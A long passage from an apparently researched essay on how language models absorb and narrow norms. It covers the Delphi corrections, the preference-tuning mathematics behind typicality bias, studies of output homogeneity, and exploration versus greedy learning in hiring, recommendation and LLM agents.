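Delphi's researchers documented how they changed the crowd's verdicts. They selected about 78,000 queries from the public demonstration, many of them about race, gender and other social identities, and paid crowdworkers to correct the answers. After retraining, Delphi's disagreement with the human rights statements fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. Crowdworkers still supplied the verdicts, but the researchers decided which subjects needed more.

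Jiang and colleagues went further in a second version, which combined Delphi's predictions with ten moral principles such as "do not kill". A procedure then looked for the judgement that best fitted both, so that "genocide if it creates jobs" could no longer pass just because job creation sounds good. Accuracy rose by 3.7 per cent on morally charged trick questions and fell by 2.0 per cent on ordinary ones. To justify the combination, Jiang and colleagues cite the philosopher John Rawls, who first proposed looking for patterns in many people's moral judgements and later argued that principles of justice should correct those judgements where they are prejudiced. They accepted a good part of Talat and colleagues' objection, but having researchers choose the principles doesn't give the public a debate either.

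Commercial developers have more ways to do this, and outsiders see less of it. They can choose the raters, write the raters' instructions, or write down the values directly, as Anthropic does in Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a list of written principles. If such choices matter, models from the same firm should resemble each other more than they resemble other firms' models. Kirgis found this pattern, and OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 formed an especially distinct group. Kirgis suggests that loyalty scores may be low because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. But firms also differ in their pretraining text, and Kirgis could not determine which stage of training produced the differences.

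Later training also seems to change models less than developers would like. Alizadeh and colleagues found that chatbots failed tests of social bias about as often as the base models they came from, which suggests that the norms in the original text remained largely intact on this subject. The researchers also applied a method that needs no human supervision, and it reduced those errors by more than half.

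### Keeping up with norms that change

Even a model that matched the public perfectly at its release would become outdated. Qiu and colleagues tried to study this across centuries in ProgressGym, their project comparing systems that follow past values with systems that forecast later ones. They used versions of Llama 3, a modern language model, to represent the people of each century. They asked each model 5,104 questions, condensed its answers into 19 numbers, such as how much weight it gives to a particular moral rule, and measured how closely two models' numbers agreed.

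In the simplest test, a system receives each century's preferences in turn and has to match them. Under one method of preference tuning, the best forecasting system beat the best following system by 6.75 to 4.28, even though forecasting systems aim past the preferences they have to match. Qiu and colleagues attribute this result to greater stability. Under the other method, following won narrowly, by 7.03 to 6.95.

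In another test, the system learns from the stand-in for the public, and the stand-in then trains on the system's answers. The score depends on how well the stand-in's values track the historical record over time. The best forecasting system scored 39.0 and the best following system 38.6, a difference too small to favour either. Some forecasting runs produced no score because the tuning had left the model unable to follow instructions.

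Using versions of Llama 3 as stand-ins for past centuries is a serious weakness, because Llama 3 had already trained on modern text. Its thirteenth-century version therefore started with knowledge of the following eight centuries. ProgressGym is better evidence that researchers can set up such a test than that any current method would pass it.

Many norms change much faster than this and apply only within a small group. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could pick up rules they could not have learned from their training data. They invented 48 arbitrary norms, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Two models that knew the norm discussed difficult exam questions with a newcomer that did not. If the newcomer broke the norm, the others replied only "No response." without telling it what it had done wrong, so it lost the benefit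 of their reasoning.

Newcomers given only a record of the last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the norm, even when they used a leading model. They did better once Wynn and colleagues added a separate component that inferred the norm and edited the newcomer's answers to fit it. But when one of the other models also had a personal habit that nobody enforced, such as adding a particular symbol, the newcomer then tended to copy the habit along with the norm.

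Wynn and colleagues next limited answers to 200 words and introduced habits such as writing a sonnet before answering, so that copying a habit left less room for the answer. Children in comparable experiments copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback. The models kept copying, and their accuracy and their compliance with the real norm both fell steeply, each by more than half for the strongest model tested.

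These were rules about wording and format, and the newcomer was a small model, so the result may not carry over to moral norms or to a large model's main training. But it suggests how learning systems could strengthen convention without anyone's approval. A system that cannot tell what a group requires from what its members happen to do may treat ordinary habits as rules, and people who rely on the system may then start to follow them.

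### The public's norms, the raters' or the developer's

Kenward and Sinclair's premise fits Delphi best, although Delphi learned the norms of its raters rather than those of the public at large. For general chatbots, the evidence favours a mixture of influences. Their ranking of misdeeds resembles the public's mainly because of the text they learn from. They also lean towards care and fairness more than most Americans do. The strength of this lean varies by firm, so developers' choices are the likeliest explanation. The raters' contribution is the hardest to isolate because developers hire them and tell them what to look for.

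In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that societies hold together without shared values because they have ways of settling conflicts, and that aligning AI may inevitably mean that one group imposes its values on others. If so, a chatbot might slow moral changes that its developer dislikes and speed up those that its developer favours. A reformer who wants people to care more about distant strangers might find today's models helpful, while someone who thinks that modern societies undervalue loyalty would be arguing against both the current trend and the models' values.

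Researchers could settle much of this by asking one model the same moral questions after pretraining, after training on ratings, and after training on the developer's written principles. They could then compare each set of answers with those of the public and the raters. Developers can most easily run this comparison because they have all the intermediate versions.

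## How training on human approval concentrates a model's answers

Even if raters' norms matched the public's exactly, tuning a model on their verdicts could exaggerate those norms by making the model give the answer most people would give almost every time. The mathematics of preference tuning explains how this can happen and why it doesn't always.

### What preference tuning maximises

The scores in preference tuning come from a reward model, the second model that learns to predict raters' rankings. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, gives the standard formula. For a given request, let π_ref(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y, and let r(y) be that answer's reward. Training looks for new probabilities π(y) that maximise

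average r(y) − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average covers answers drawn from the new model. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over those same answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they drift apart. The number β sets the price of drifting.

This problem has an exact solution:

π_tuned(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can check the solution by rearranging it as r(y) = β log(π_tuned(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z and substituting that into the objective. The π_ref terms cancel, leaving β log Z − β · D(π ‖ π_tuned). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π_tuned, so π_tuned maximizes the objective.

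Tuning multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward. An answer with an old probability of zero stays at zero. Two answers with equal rewards keep their old odds relative to each other, so tuning on perfect rewards would not narrow the choice among equally good answers.

In practice, rewards are seldom exactly equal, and a small β magnifies the differences. With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by about 20. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a mathematical result that common combinations of reward and penalty concentrate a model's answers, so the penalty alone does not preserve the reference model's variety.

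Some of these gaps appear where people see little difference. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 people rated each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, and the researchers compared the average ratings with the scores of six leading reward models. The scores matched the ratings less closely among answers that people rated about equally, and among answers that people disagreed about. Part of this drop is a statistical artefact, because any judge looks less accurate when the differences are small. The weaker agreement still affects tuning, because a reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score and tuning acts on any difference.

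### Raters who favour familiar text

If errors in the reward were random, they would favour different kinds of answer on different requests. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed that the errors have a common direction. Psychologists have long found that people like things more when they are familiar and easy to process, so raters may favour typical text beyond what its quality deserves. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. They use the reference model's own probabilities as the measure of what is typical, which gives

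r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's real merit and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the solution above raises the reference probabilities to a power:

π_tuned(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

When α/β is 2, the exponent is 3. If the reference model gives three equally good answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, cubing them gives 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives about 0.885, 0.111 and 0.004. The odds of the first answer against the third rise from 6 to 1 to 216 to 1, even though the two are rated equally good. The entropy falls from 1.30 bits to 0.54.

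In the planning office example, the same exponent raises the gabled share of the model's proposals from 90 per cent to more than 99.99 per cent if the committee likes all six known designs equally. One of the other five designs would then appear about once in 18,000 proposals.

A better answer can still become the most likely one, but the bias increases how much better it has to be. For the third answer in the example to become as likely as the first, its true reward has to be higher by about 1.8β without the bias and by about 5.4β with it. Rare answers need the largest margin. If the reference model proposes a house on stilts once in 10,000 times, the true reward of that answer has to exceed that of the gabled house by about 9β without the bias and by about 27β with it.

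### How strong the bias is

To measure α, the strength of raters' preference for typical answers, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to call the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. Across four other preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in roughly 52 to 62 per cent of cases. GPT-4 had supplied the preference judgments in one of those datasets, so replacing people with a model does not remove the pattern.

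These estimates cannot be put directly into the exponent, because the derivation uses the probability of a whole answer and the test used the average log-probability per token. For answers of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the per-token average is only 0.0057 on the scale of the whole answer. With β at 0.1, the exponent would then be 1.057 instead of 3, and the probabilities in the example would barely change, to about 0.613, 0.295 and 0.092. But long answers can differ enormously in total probability, and at the same β, a gap of one standard deviation in the HelpSteer data would multiply the odds by about 33. The measurements are therefore much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for any particular size.

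Part of α may reflect raters rewarding real merit that the correctness score misses, rather than bias. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and clear prose may well be more typical.

### How alike models' answers are

In an early test that Skobelev and colleagues review, Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that preference tuning made a model's summaries less varied, both for the same source text and across different texts. However, it made no meaningful difference to the variety of responses to instructions.

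In *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known of the larger studies, Jiang and colleagues gave each model 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers to each. They reported detailed results for 25 models. They measured similarity with embeddings, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82 on average. When asked for a motto for a page about wealth and self-help, two models from the same developer produced identical sentences.

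For comparison, random pairs of answers to different requests had similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that this baseline is far too easy to exceed, because two answers about a phone case will share a topic and a vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, about 61 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is about two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas, which is still a large difference but much smaller than the first comparison suggested.

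Their other main criticism concerns the study's main example, in which 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time and their answers appeared to fall into only two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and found many small groups besides the river. But the river appeared in 80.5 per cent of their answers, and in 90.2 per cent of 2,150 answers that the original team shared with them, so their correction makes the concentration on this topic look worse. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, which makes it a poor example of the typical case.

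A river is also a very old human metaphor for time, and without people's answers nobody can tell whether the models use it more often than people do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online pilot to collect human answers, but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Wenger and Kenett gave standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people, and the models' answers were more alike than the people's. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of Copenhagen found that language models produced less varied output than a basic web search. A search returns pages by many authors, so this is a demanding standard for one model, but it is a reasonable one for somebody deciding where to look for information.

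Models from different developers may also be giving increasingly similar answers. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When the task was to list unusual uses for everyday objects such as a shoe or a hammer, the average distance between answers from different developers' models fell from about 0.50 among the earliest releases to below 0.40 among the latest. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Both declines held in all 1,000 reruns with different choices of model from each developer.

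The large decline was measured on ten objects, with one answer per model for each object and one embedding for each whole list of uses. The distance between embeddings could therefore fall because newer models lay out their lists more similarly, even if their ideas have not become more alike. Two models can also each become more inventive while becoming more similar, so Patel and colleagues go too far in taking the trend as a sign that models are becoming less creative.

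### Where in training the variety disappears

A finished model has been through several kinds of training, so these comparisons between finished models, or with people, don't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Karouzos and colleagues measured how the variety of answers changed at each training stage of the open model Olmo 3. They compared a "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, with an "Instruct" version, which answers directly. On each of 15 tasks, they drew 16 answers per request and measured variety as the average embedding distance between those answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

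| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitating good answers | Preference tuning | Final reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

In both versions, most of the loss of variety came before preference tuning. The Think version imitated answers from just two other models, while Instruct used a wider range of sources, and Karouzos and colleagues think this explains why imitation reduced Think's variety more. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct started from the Think version after its imitation stage and then regained some variety. A third group of versions was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model and kept 93 per cent of their variety on average.

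This substantially qualifies the claim about human approval. A typicality bias among raters cannot explain a loss that happens before any ratings are used in training. The bias may contribute indirectly if the models that supplied the answers to imitate had been through preference tuning, but the Olmo results don't measure how much. The preference data for Instruct also included judgments from a GPT model, so the 23 points lost at that stage can't be attributed to human raters alone.

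Average embedding distance has the weaknesses Su and colleagues identified, and other measures in the same study changed less. Vocabulary variety held steady or rose, and the finished models' answers to many requests still made logically different claims. The answers became more uniform in meaning, but not equally so in wording or stance.

### How much of the lost variety was error

A model's answers can become less varied simply because it makes fewer mistakes. To separate lost errors from lost alternatives, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only, on six tasks where a program could check the result. For instructions with strict format requirements, 83 per cent of the narrowing remained, compared with 57 to 64 per cent for mathematics, 38 per cent for one set of programming problems and less than 10 per cent for another. The narrowing therefore reflects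 both fewer errors and fewer correct alternatives, in proportions that depend on the task.

Training raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 56 per cent for the base model to 93 per cent for the Think version when each had one attempt. With 16 attempts, every version, including the base model, found a correct answer at least 94 per cent of the time, so the training had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

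Stories have no correct answer, so this method does not work for them. The base model's 16 stories per prompt had about as much variety as 6.9 entirely different ones, compared with 2.6 for the finished models. A language model acting as judge preferred the finished models' stories more than 97 per cent of the time, though it probably shares some of the preferences that narrowed them. A reader who wants one good story benefits from the finished models, but a publisher who wants a hundred different ones may not.

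Concentration does the most harm when the most common answer is wrong. One of the tasks, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers usually improves accuracy, but it made every model less accurate on TruthfulQA because the models repeatedly gave the misconception.

### Recovering variety by asking differently

Tuning makes alternative answers rare but does not necessarily remove them, so a user may still be able to get them. The crudest method is to ask repeatedly. In the worked example, someone who wanted a 95 per cent chance of seeing the third answer would need to ask the untuned model 29 times and the tuned model about 730 times.

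An easier method is to reword the request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five phrasings, one of which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the measured variety, and the poet phrasing nearly tripled one measure of it. Under the strongest phrasings, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers that a labelling model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been due to chance. Much of the new variety may have been in the imagery around the ideas.

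*Verbalized Sampling* is named after another remedy, asking a model for several answers with their probabilities, as in "Tell 5 jokes with their probabilities". A narrowed model asked for one joke gives its most typical joke, but when asked for a set, it gives its most typical set, which contains different jokes. The table compares this method with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list. Scores range from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more varied answers.

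| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The plain list accounts for well over half of the gain on every task, and for nearly all of it on jokes. Human raters broadly confirmed the result for jokes, but saw much less benefit from the plain list on poems and hardly any on stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that, on simple questions, asking for probabilities along with the list added little or made the results worse. With GPT-4o, a plain list of up to 100 answers covered 93 per cent of the possible answers, and the best version with probabilities covered 87 per cent. A user who asks only for a plain list will probably get most of the benefit.

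Stories requested with probabilities scored slightly lower for quality, by about three points on average, and the drop was larger in smaller models. This method also restored only some of the lost variety. In Tulu 3, another open model, the variety score fell from 22.5 before the later training to 5.3 after preference tuning, and asking for probabilities raised it only to about 15.

This method mostly recovers the variety already present in existing text. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name an American state, the probabilities they wrote down came closer to how often the states appeared in a large collection of web pages. This corrects the models' exaggerated preference for common answers, but California remains more likely than Vermont. Asking only for answers below a chosen probability increased variety further in tests on one model. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity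 in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having a model reason in several languages widened the range of cultural knowledge and values in its answers.

These methods work only if somebody thinks to use them. A developer can build them into a product, but otherwise the applicant who types "suggest a house" will get a gabled one.

### Changing the training itself

Developers can instead try to cancel the bias during training. Song describes a method called DivPO that filters the preference data to keep good but rare answers. In the derivation, this filtering counteracts α. If the filter overshot slightly and made α/β equal to −0.5, the exponent would be 0.5, and answers with initial probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would end at about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The filter cannot help an answer that never appears among the candidates.

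Other methods, such as DARLING, reward variety directly. The simplest mathematical version adds a bonus of η times the entropy of the model's answers. The exponent on the reference probabilities then becomes (β + α)/(β + η), and setting η equal to α restores the original odds among equally good answers. But the bonus also divides the true reward by β + η instead of β. With η = α and α/β = 2, the true reward counts only a third as much as it did without the bonus. A developer who wants variety without this loss needs a reliable measure of quality and a measure of variety that doesn't count rewording.

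Widening the examples used for imitation is a limited remedy for lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing on many source models, and Instruct did lose less variety than Think at that stage, but it had slightly less left by the end of training.

The most encouraging result comes from training on what many people said instead of on which answers raters approved. Skobelev and colleagues trained four small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on responses from three large social surveys. They divided how often two of a model's answers to the same question matched by how often two people's answers did. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a higher ratio means they are less varied. The worked example would score 1.73 against its own starting point. Three of the four models began between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough survey data all four came close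 to 1.

In programming tasks, the models started both above and below the human level, from 0.74 to 1.64, and training them to imitate people moved them towards it from both directions. So models are not always too narrow, and imitation can make their answers more varied. Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the gap between a model's matching rate and people's is at most the square root of the divergence between the two sets of answers. A model that learns the human distribution closely enough must therefore give answers about as varied as people's.

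This requires a large sample of real answers to each kind of question, which is easier to find for surveys than for flood-proof house designs. It also aims to copy those answers faithfully, so the planning office's model would go back to the town's old mix of designs, which had no stilts.

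## Why a system that learns only from its own choices can miss better options

A system can also learn from results instead of old answers. If the planning office recorded which houses flooded, its model might come to favour stilts, but only after someone had built a house on them. Outcome data exist only for options that someone chose, which researchers call the selective-labels problem.

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied a large American company whose recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants on their résumés alone. The company knew which of the remaining 5 per cent it hired, but it could not know how many of the rejected applicants it would have hired after an interview. More records of the same kind would not have filled this gap. Li and colleagues describe two common ways of training a screening program despite it, both of which assume that the recruiters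 were right. Some developers train the program to predict whether a recruiter would grant an interview, and others treat everyone who was not interviewed as someone the firm would not have hired.

### How one failure can end a trial

Suppose a help desk uses a program to choose between two repairs for a common computer fault. The familiar repair has worked 60 per cent of the time over thousands of cases. A new repair would work 80 per cent of the time, but nobody knows that yet. The program is a greedy learner, meaning it always picks the option that currently looks best and never tries one just to learn about it.

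The program needs a starting estimate for the new repair. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior works like an imaginary record of *a* successes and *b* failures, so the estimate is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each real success adds 1 to *a* and each real failure adds 1 to *b*. Under a Beta(1, 1) prior the estimate is 50 per cent, which is below 60 per cent, so the program never tries the new repair and never gets a result that could correct the estimate.

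A Beta(2, 1) prior gives an estimate of two thirds, so the program tries the new repair. The first trial fails one time in five, which changes the record to Beta(2, 2) and lowers the estimate to 50 per cent. The program then goes back to the familiar repair for good. If the first trial succeeds, two failures right after it also bring the estimate down to 50 per cent. Over all such sequences, the program permanently drops the better repair about 32 per cent of the time, even if it settles ties in favour of the new one. Each time that happens, the help desk has about 200 avoidable failures in every thousand later cases.

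A greedy learner's lasting mistakes are mostly underestimates. If luck makes a bad option look good, the learner keeps choosing it and soon collects enough evidence to correct the estimate. But it stops choosing a good option that bad luck has made look poor, so it collects no further evidence about that option. This can leave its estimates of unfamiliar options too low even if nobody is prejudiced against them. Prejudice makes the problem worse when it sets the starting estimate, because an option that people already distrust may never be tried.

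### What an exploration bonus changes

The usual remedy is to add a bonus for uncertainty. One simple version scores each option as

score = estimate + 1.96 × standard deviation

where the standard deviation of a Beta(*a*, *b*) record is √(*ab* / ((*a* + *b*)²(*a* + *b* + 1))). It shrinks as results come in. The familiar repair has such a long record that its bonus is almost zero, and its score stays at about 0.600. The table follows the new repair through an unlucky start.

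| Failures in a row | Estimate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.462 | 1.129 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.438 | 0.938 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.392 | 0.792 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.349 | 0.683 |
| 4 | 0.286 | 0.313 | 0.599 |

The program now gives up on a repair only after four straight failures. A repair that works 80 per cent of the time has a 1 in 625 chance of failing four times in a row. With the other unlucky sequences included, the chance of losing the better repair falls from 32 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

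The bonus loses some successes when the new option is bad. If the new repair worked only 30 per cent of the time, the program would still have to try it at least four times before dropping it, losing an average of 0.3 successes per trial. That loss is small compared with 200 lost successes per thousand cases, but a help desk that expects only five more such faults has no reason to accept it.

### Choosing whom to interview

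Li and colleagues compared a greedy program with an exploring one on 88,666 applications that the company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. They trained both programs on the first two years. Each program then selected as many of the 39,947 later applicants for interviews as the recruiters had. Both predicted whether the company would hire an applicant it interviewed, and both retrained after every 100 applicants. The greedy program was therefore more up to date than many commercial programs, which firms often train only once.

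The exploring program scored each applicant as

predicted chance of hiring + 1.96 × √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x lists the applicant's education, work history, demographic group and other characteristics, and x̄ is the average. V measures how much each characteristic varies in the data collected so far, and its inverse gives more weight to traits that are rare in those data.

| Who chose | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Women's share of interviews | Hired after interview |
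|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Greedy program | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring program | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13 per cent of applicants, so the greedy program cut their already low share of interviews by more than half. However, it chose more women than either the recruiters or the exploring program.

The programs' hiring rates are estimates, because many of the people they chose never had an interview. Li and colleagues inferred the missing outcomes from similar applicants who did. This inference would mislead if recruiters had screened out people for weaknesses that the data did not record, but it looks reasonable. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those who got past strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those who got past lenient ones.

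Exploration widened the pool, and the exploring program's estimated hiring rate was only slightly below the greedy program's. The two rates were level by the end of the period, but the estimates were noisy, and the study has no clear evidence that the firm's program learned anything from exploring. The retrospective design also slowed learning, because a program could add the outcome for a person it selected only if the recruiters had interviewed that person.

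Li and colleagues showed the benefit of learning in a simulation where Black applicants' chance of being hired rose steadily to 100 per cent. The exploring program detected the rise quickly, and the greedy one much later. When they instead simulated a fall in minority applicants' quality, the exploring program chose far fewer of them, an adjustment a quota would not have made. On the real data, a greedy program with a quota matching the applicant pool had an estimated hiring rate of only about 10 per cent.

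All these results measure "quality" by whether the firm's own managers wanted to hire the person and the person accepted, which is largely a judgement of acceptability. The exploring program searched for unfamiliar people who met the firm's usual standard, so it could not have shown that the standard was wrong. Job performance would be a better test, but the firm had ratings or promotion records for only a few hundred of the people it hired.

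### Giving unknown videos a chance

Recommendation platforms can experiment on a much larger scale. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) report live experiments by Google on a short-video platform with billions of users. They explain that an ordinary trial, which gives some users one system and the rest another, misses much of the value of exploration because both groups share one library of videos. When the exploring system finds a good video, the other system can recommend it too, so the comparison shows only the downside of exploring.

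Su and colleagues therefore randomly divided both the users and the videos, so that each group of users saw only its own part of the library. In one part, the system reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive reactions, it was no longer eligible for those slots and had to compete with the rest. The researchers counted only the reactions that came afterwards.

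The number of videos that gained more than 100 positive reactions within a week rose by 119 per cent. Over three months, the numbers passing 10,000, one million and ten million each rose by roughly half. The system had therefore been overlooking future hits as well as videos with a small audience. The gap also grew over time, partly because creators responded by making more videos that found an audience.

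The evidence that viewers benefited is less direct. When Su and colleagues hid a random portion of the library from some users for four weeks, the number of satisfied daily users fell, and it fell further when they hid more. They infer that enlarging the library through exploration would raise satisfaction. This is plausible, although hiding random videos is not the exact opposite of promoting obscure ones. In a separate six-week trial, a ranking system that factored in the uncertainty of its predictions increased the number of satisfied users and led to a 1.25 per cent rise in the number of topics a user reacted to positively. "Satisfied" here is a prediction from survey data, so the topic count is stronger evidence that people's interests widened.

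### When a greedy learner explores anyway

Greedy learning sometimes succeeds, because differences between cases can force a program to try options it would otherwise avoid. Suppose one computer in ten is an old model on which the familiar repair works only 20 per cent of the time, while the new repair works 80 per cent of the time on every machine. After one failure, the program estimates that the new repair works 50 per cent of the time. It returns to the familiar repair on ordinary computers but keeps using the new one on old computers, because 50 per cent is better than 20.

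Those cases supply the missing evidence. Eight successes in the next ten trials would raise the estimate to 71 per cent, and the program would then switch to the new repair on every machine. It would abandon the new repair for good only if a run of bad luck pushed the estimate below 20 per cent. Eight failures at the start would do this, but the chance of that is about 3 in a million. Similarly, an applicant who insists on stilts would give the planning office the evidence it lacks.

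This escape works only if the program is right that results on old computers carry over to ordinary ones. If the new repair worked badly on old machines but well on ordinary ones, the same evidence would mislead the program. The cases must also vary in a way that makes the neglected option attractive for some of them, which is not guaranteed.

Li and colleagues add that a greedy program may do as well as an exploring one, or better, when it starts with plenty of data and the world is not changing. For example, a firm with long records of every kind of applicant would gain little from exploring. The risk of missing a better option is greatest when there is little data on it, as with anything new.

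### Who pays for a trial

Exploration can do more harm in medicine than in repair work, because a failed drug can kill, while a failed repair wastes an afternoon. After one failure, the exploring program would choose an option with an estimated success rate of 50 per cent over one with 60 per cent. If these were medical treatments, the next patient would give up ten percentage points of expected success so that later patients might do better. Greedy learning also harms the later patients who would have recovered on the 80 per cent treatment, but they are unlikely to complain because nobody can identify them.

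A doctor who owes each patient the best treatment on current evidence has a reason to be greedy. This conflicts with a health service's reason to explore, which is that it is responsible for patients over many years. Asking for volunteers reduces the conflict, as does starting with patients for whom the familiar treatment works badly, as the greedy program did with old computers. For some options, a simulation can replace the first trials. For example, a simulated flood can test a house design before anyone lives in the house.

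Even harmless trials can put some people at a disadvantage. The hiring study had a fixed number of interviews, so every exploratory interview took a place from another applicant. Asian applicants received 57 per cent of the recruiters' interviews but only 43 per cent of the exploring program's. Exploration on a video platform is much easier to justify, because each viewer only sees an occasional dull video.

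### Whether language models explore without help

A language model used as an agent, taking a series of actions and seeing their results, faces the same choice between exploring and using what already works. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, using a setup much like the help desk. A model chose 50 times which of two assistants should answer an arithmetic question, and it saw the running record before each choice. One assistant was correct 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. In 30 runs each, GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model tended to settle on one assistant within a few rounds, often the worse one, and stay with it.

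Choosing the worse assistant is an easy mistake to make here, and a small one. Even after 25 trials of each, the worse assistant would be ahead about one time in five, and using it for all 50 questions would give only about five fewer correct answers. The early commitment is more revealing than the wrong choice, because a standard exploring algorithm given the same task kept testing both assistants. In more complex tasks, Choi and colleagues found that telling models to balance exploration against exploitation often worked less well than choosing assistants at random, while a formula with an explicit uncertainty bonus improved results.

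Making a model's choices more random is a poor substitute for exploration, because a random choice is as likely to repeat a well-tested option as to try the most informative one. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that added randomness mostly changed how the models' behaviour looked and left their underlying strategy the same.

The names of the options also affect a system's choices, and this effect is the one most closely linked to existing opinion. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave three models a choice of three options with different rewards and changed only the labels. In one version, the options were farm fields with names such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert". The study scored each model's lost reward from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. With meaningless labels,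 Qwen3-32B lost about 0.16, close to the 0.15 of a standard exploring algorithm. When the worst option had the label "Highest", the model's loss rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the setting.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mostly resisted misleading labels, although its loss reached 0.56 on a clothing task where the labels drew on general knowledge. Each condition had only ten runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. Labels are usually informative outside such tests, and the models did better with informative labels. Telling the models to explore made them try more options, which generally reduced losses when labels were misleading and increased them when labels were helpful.

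Part of the problem may be that agents learn from expert demonstrations, which usually show the direct route to a goal and leave out the search that found it. In the demonstrations that *Clearing the Fog* (2026) examined, only 0.10 per cent of actions were exploratory, and later reinforcement learning did not restore exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found that reinforcement learning aimed at completing tasks can reduce exploration further. One small model discovered 28.5 per cent of the important places and objects in its test environments before this training and 18.8 per cent after it.

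In scientific work, language models seem to miss better options less because of fixed beliefs than because they rely too much on recent results. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five leading models choose experiments from seven datasets on subjects such as proteins and catalysts. The models mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of their written reasoning, yet they picked experiments similar to those already done. They also changed their beliefs too much in response to new data, rather than relying too much on what they had learned in training. Removing the record of past experiments from the prompt restored exploration.

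This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply repeat received opinion. It conflicts less with the results on labels than it may seem to, because Austin and colleagues found that an attractive name had much less influence once the option returned a negative reward. Both results could occur because models settle on the first option that appears to work, and received opinion mainly affects which options they try first.

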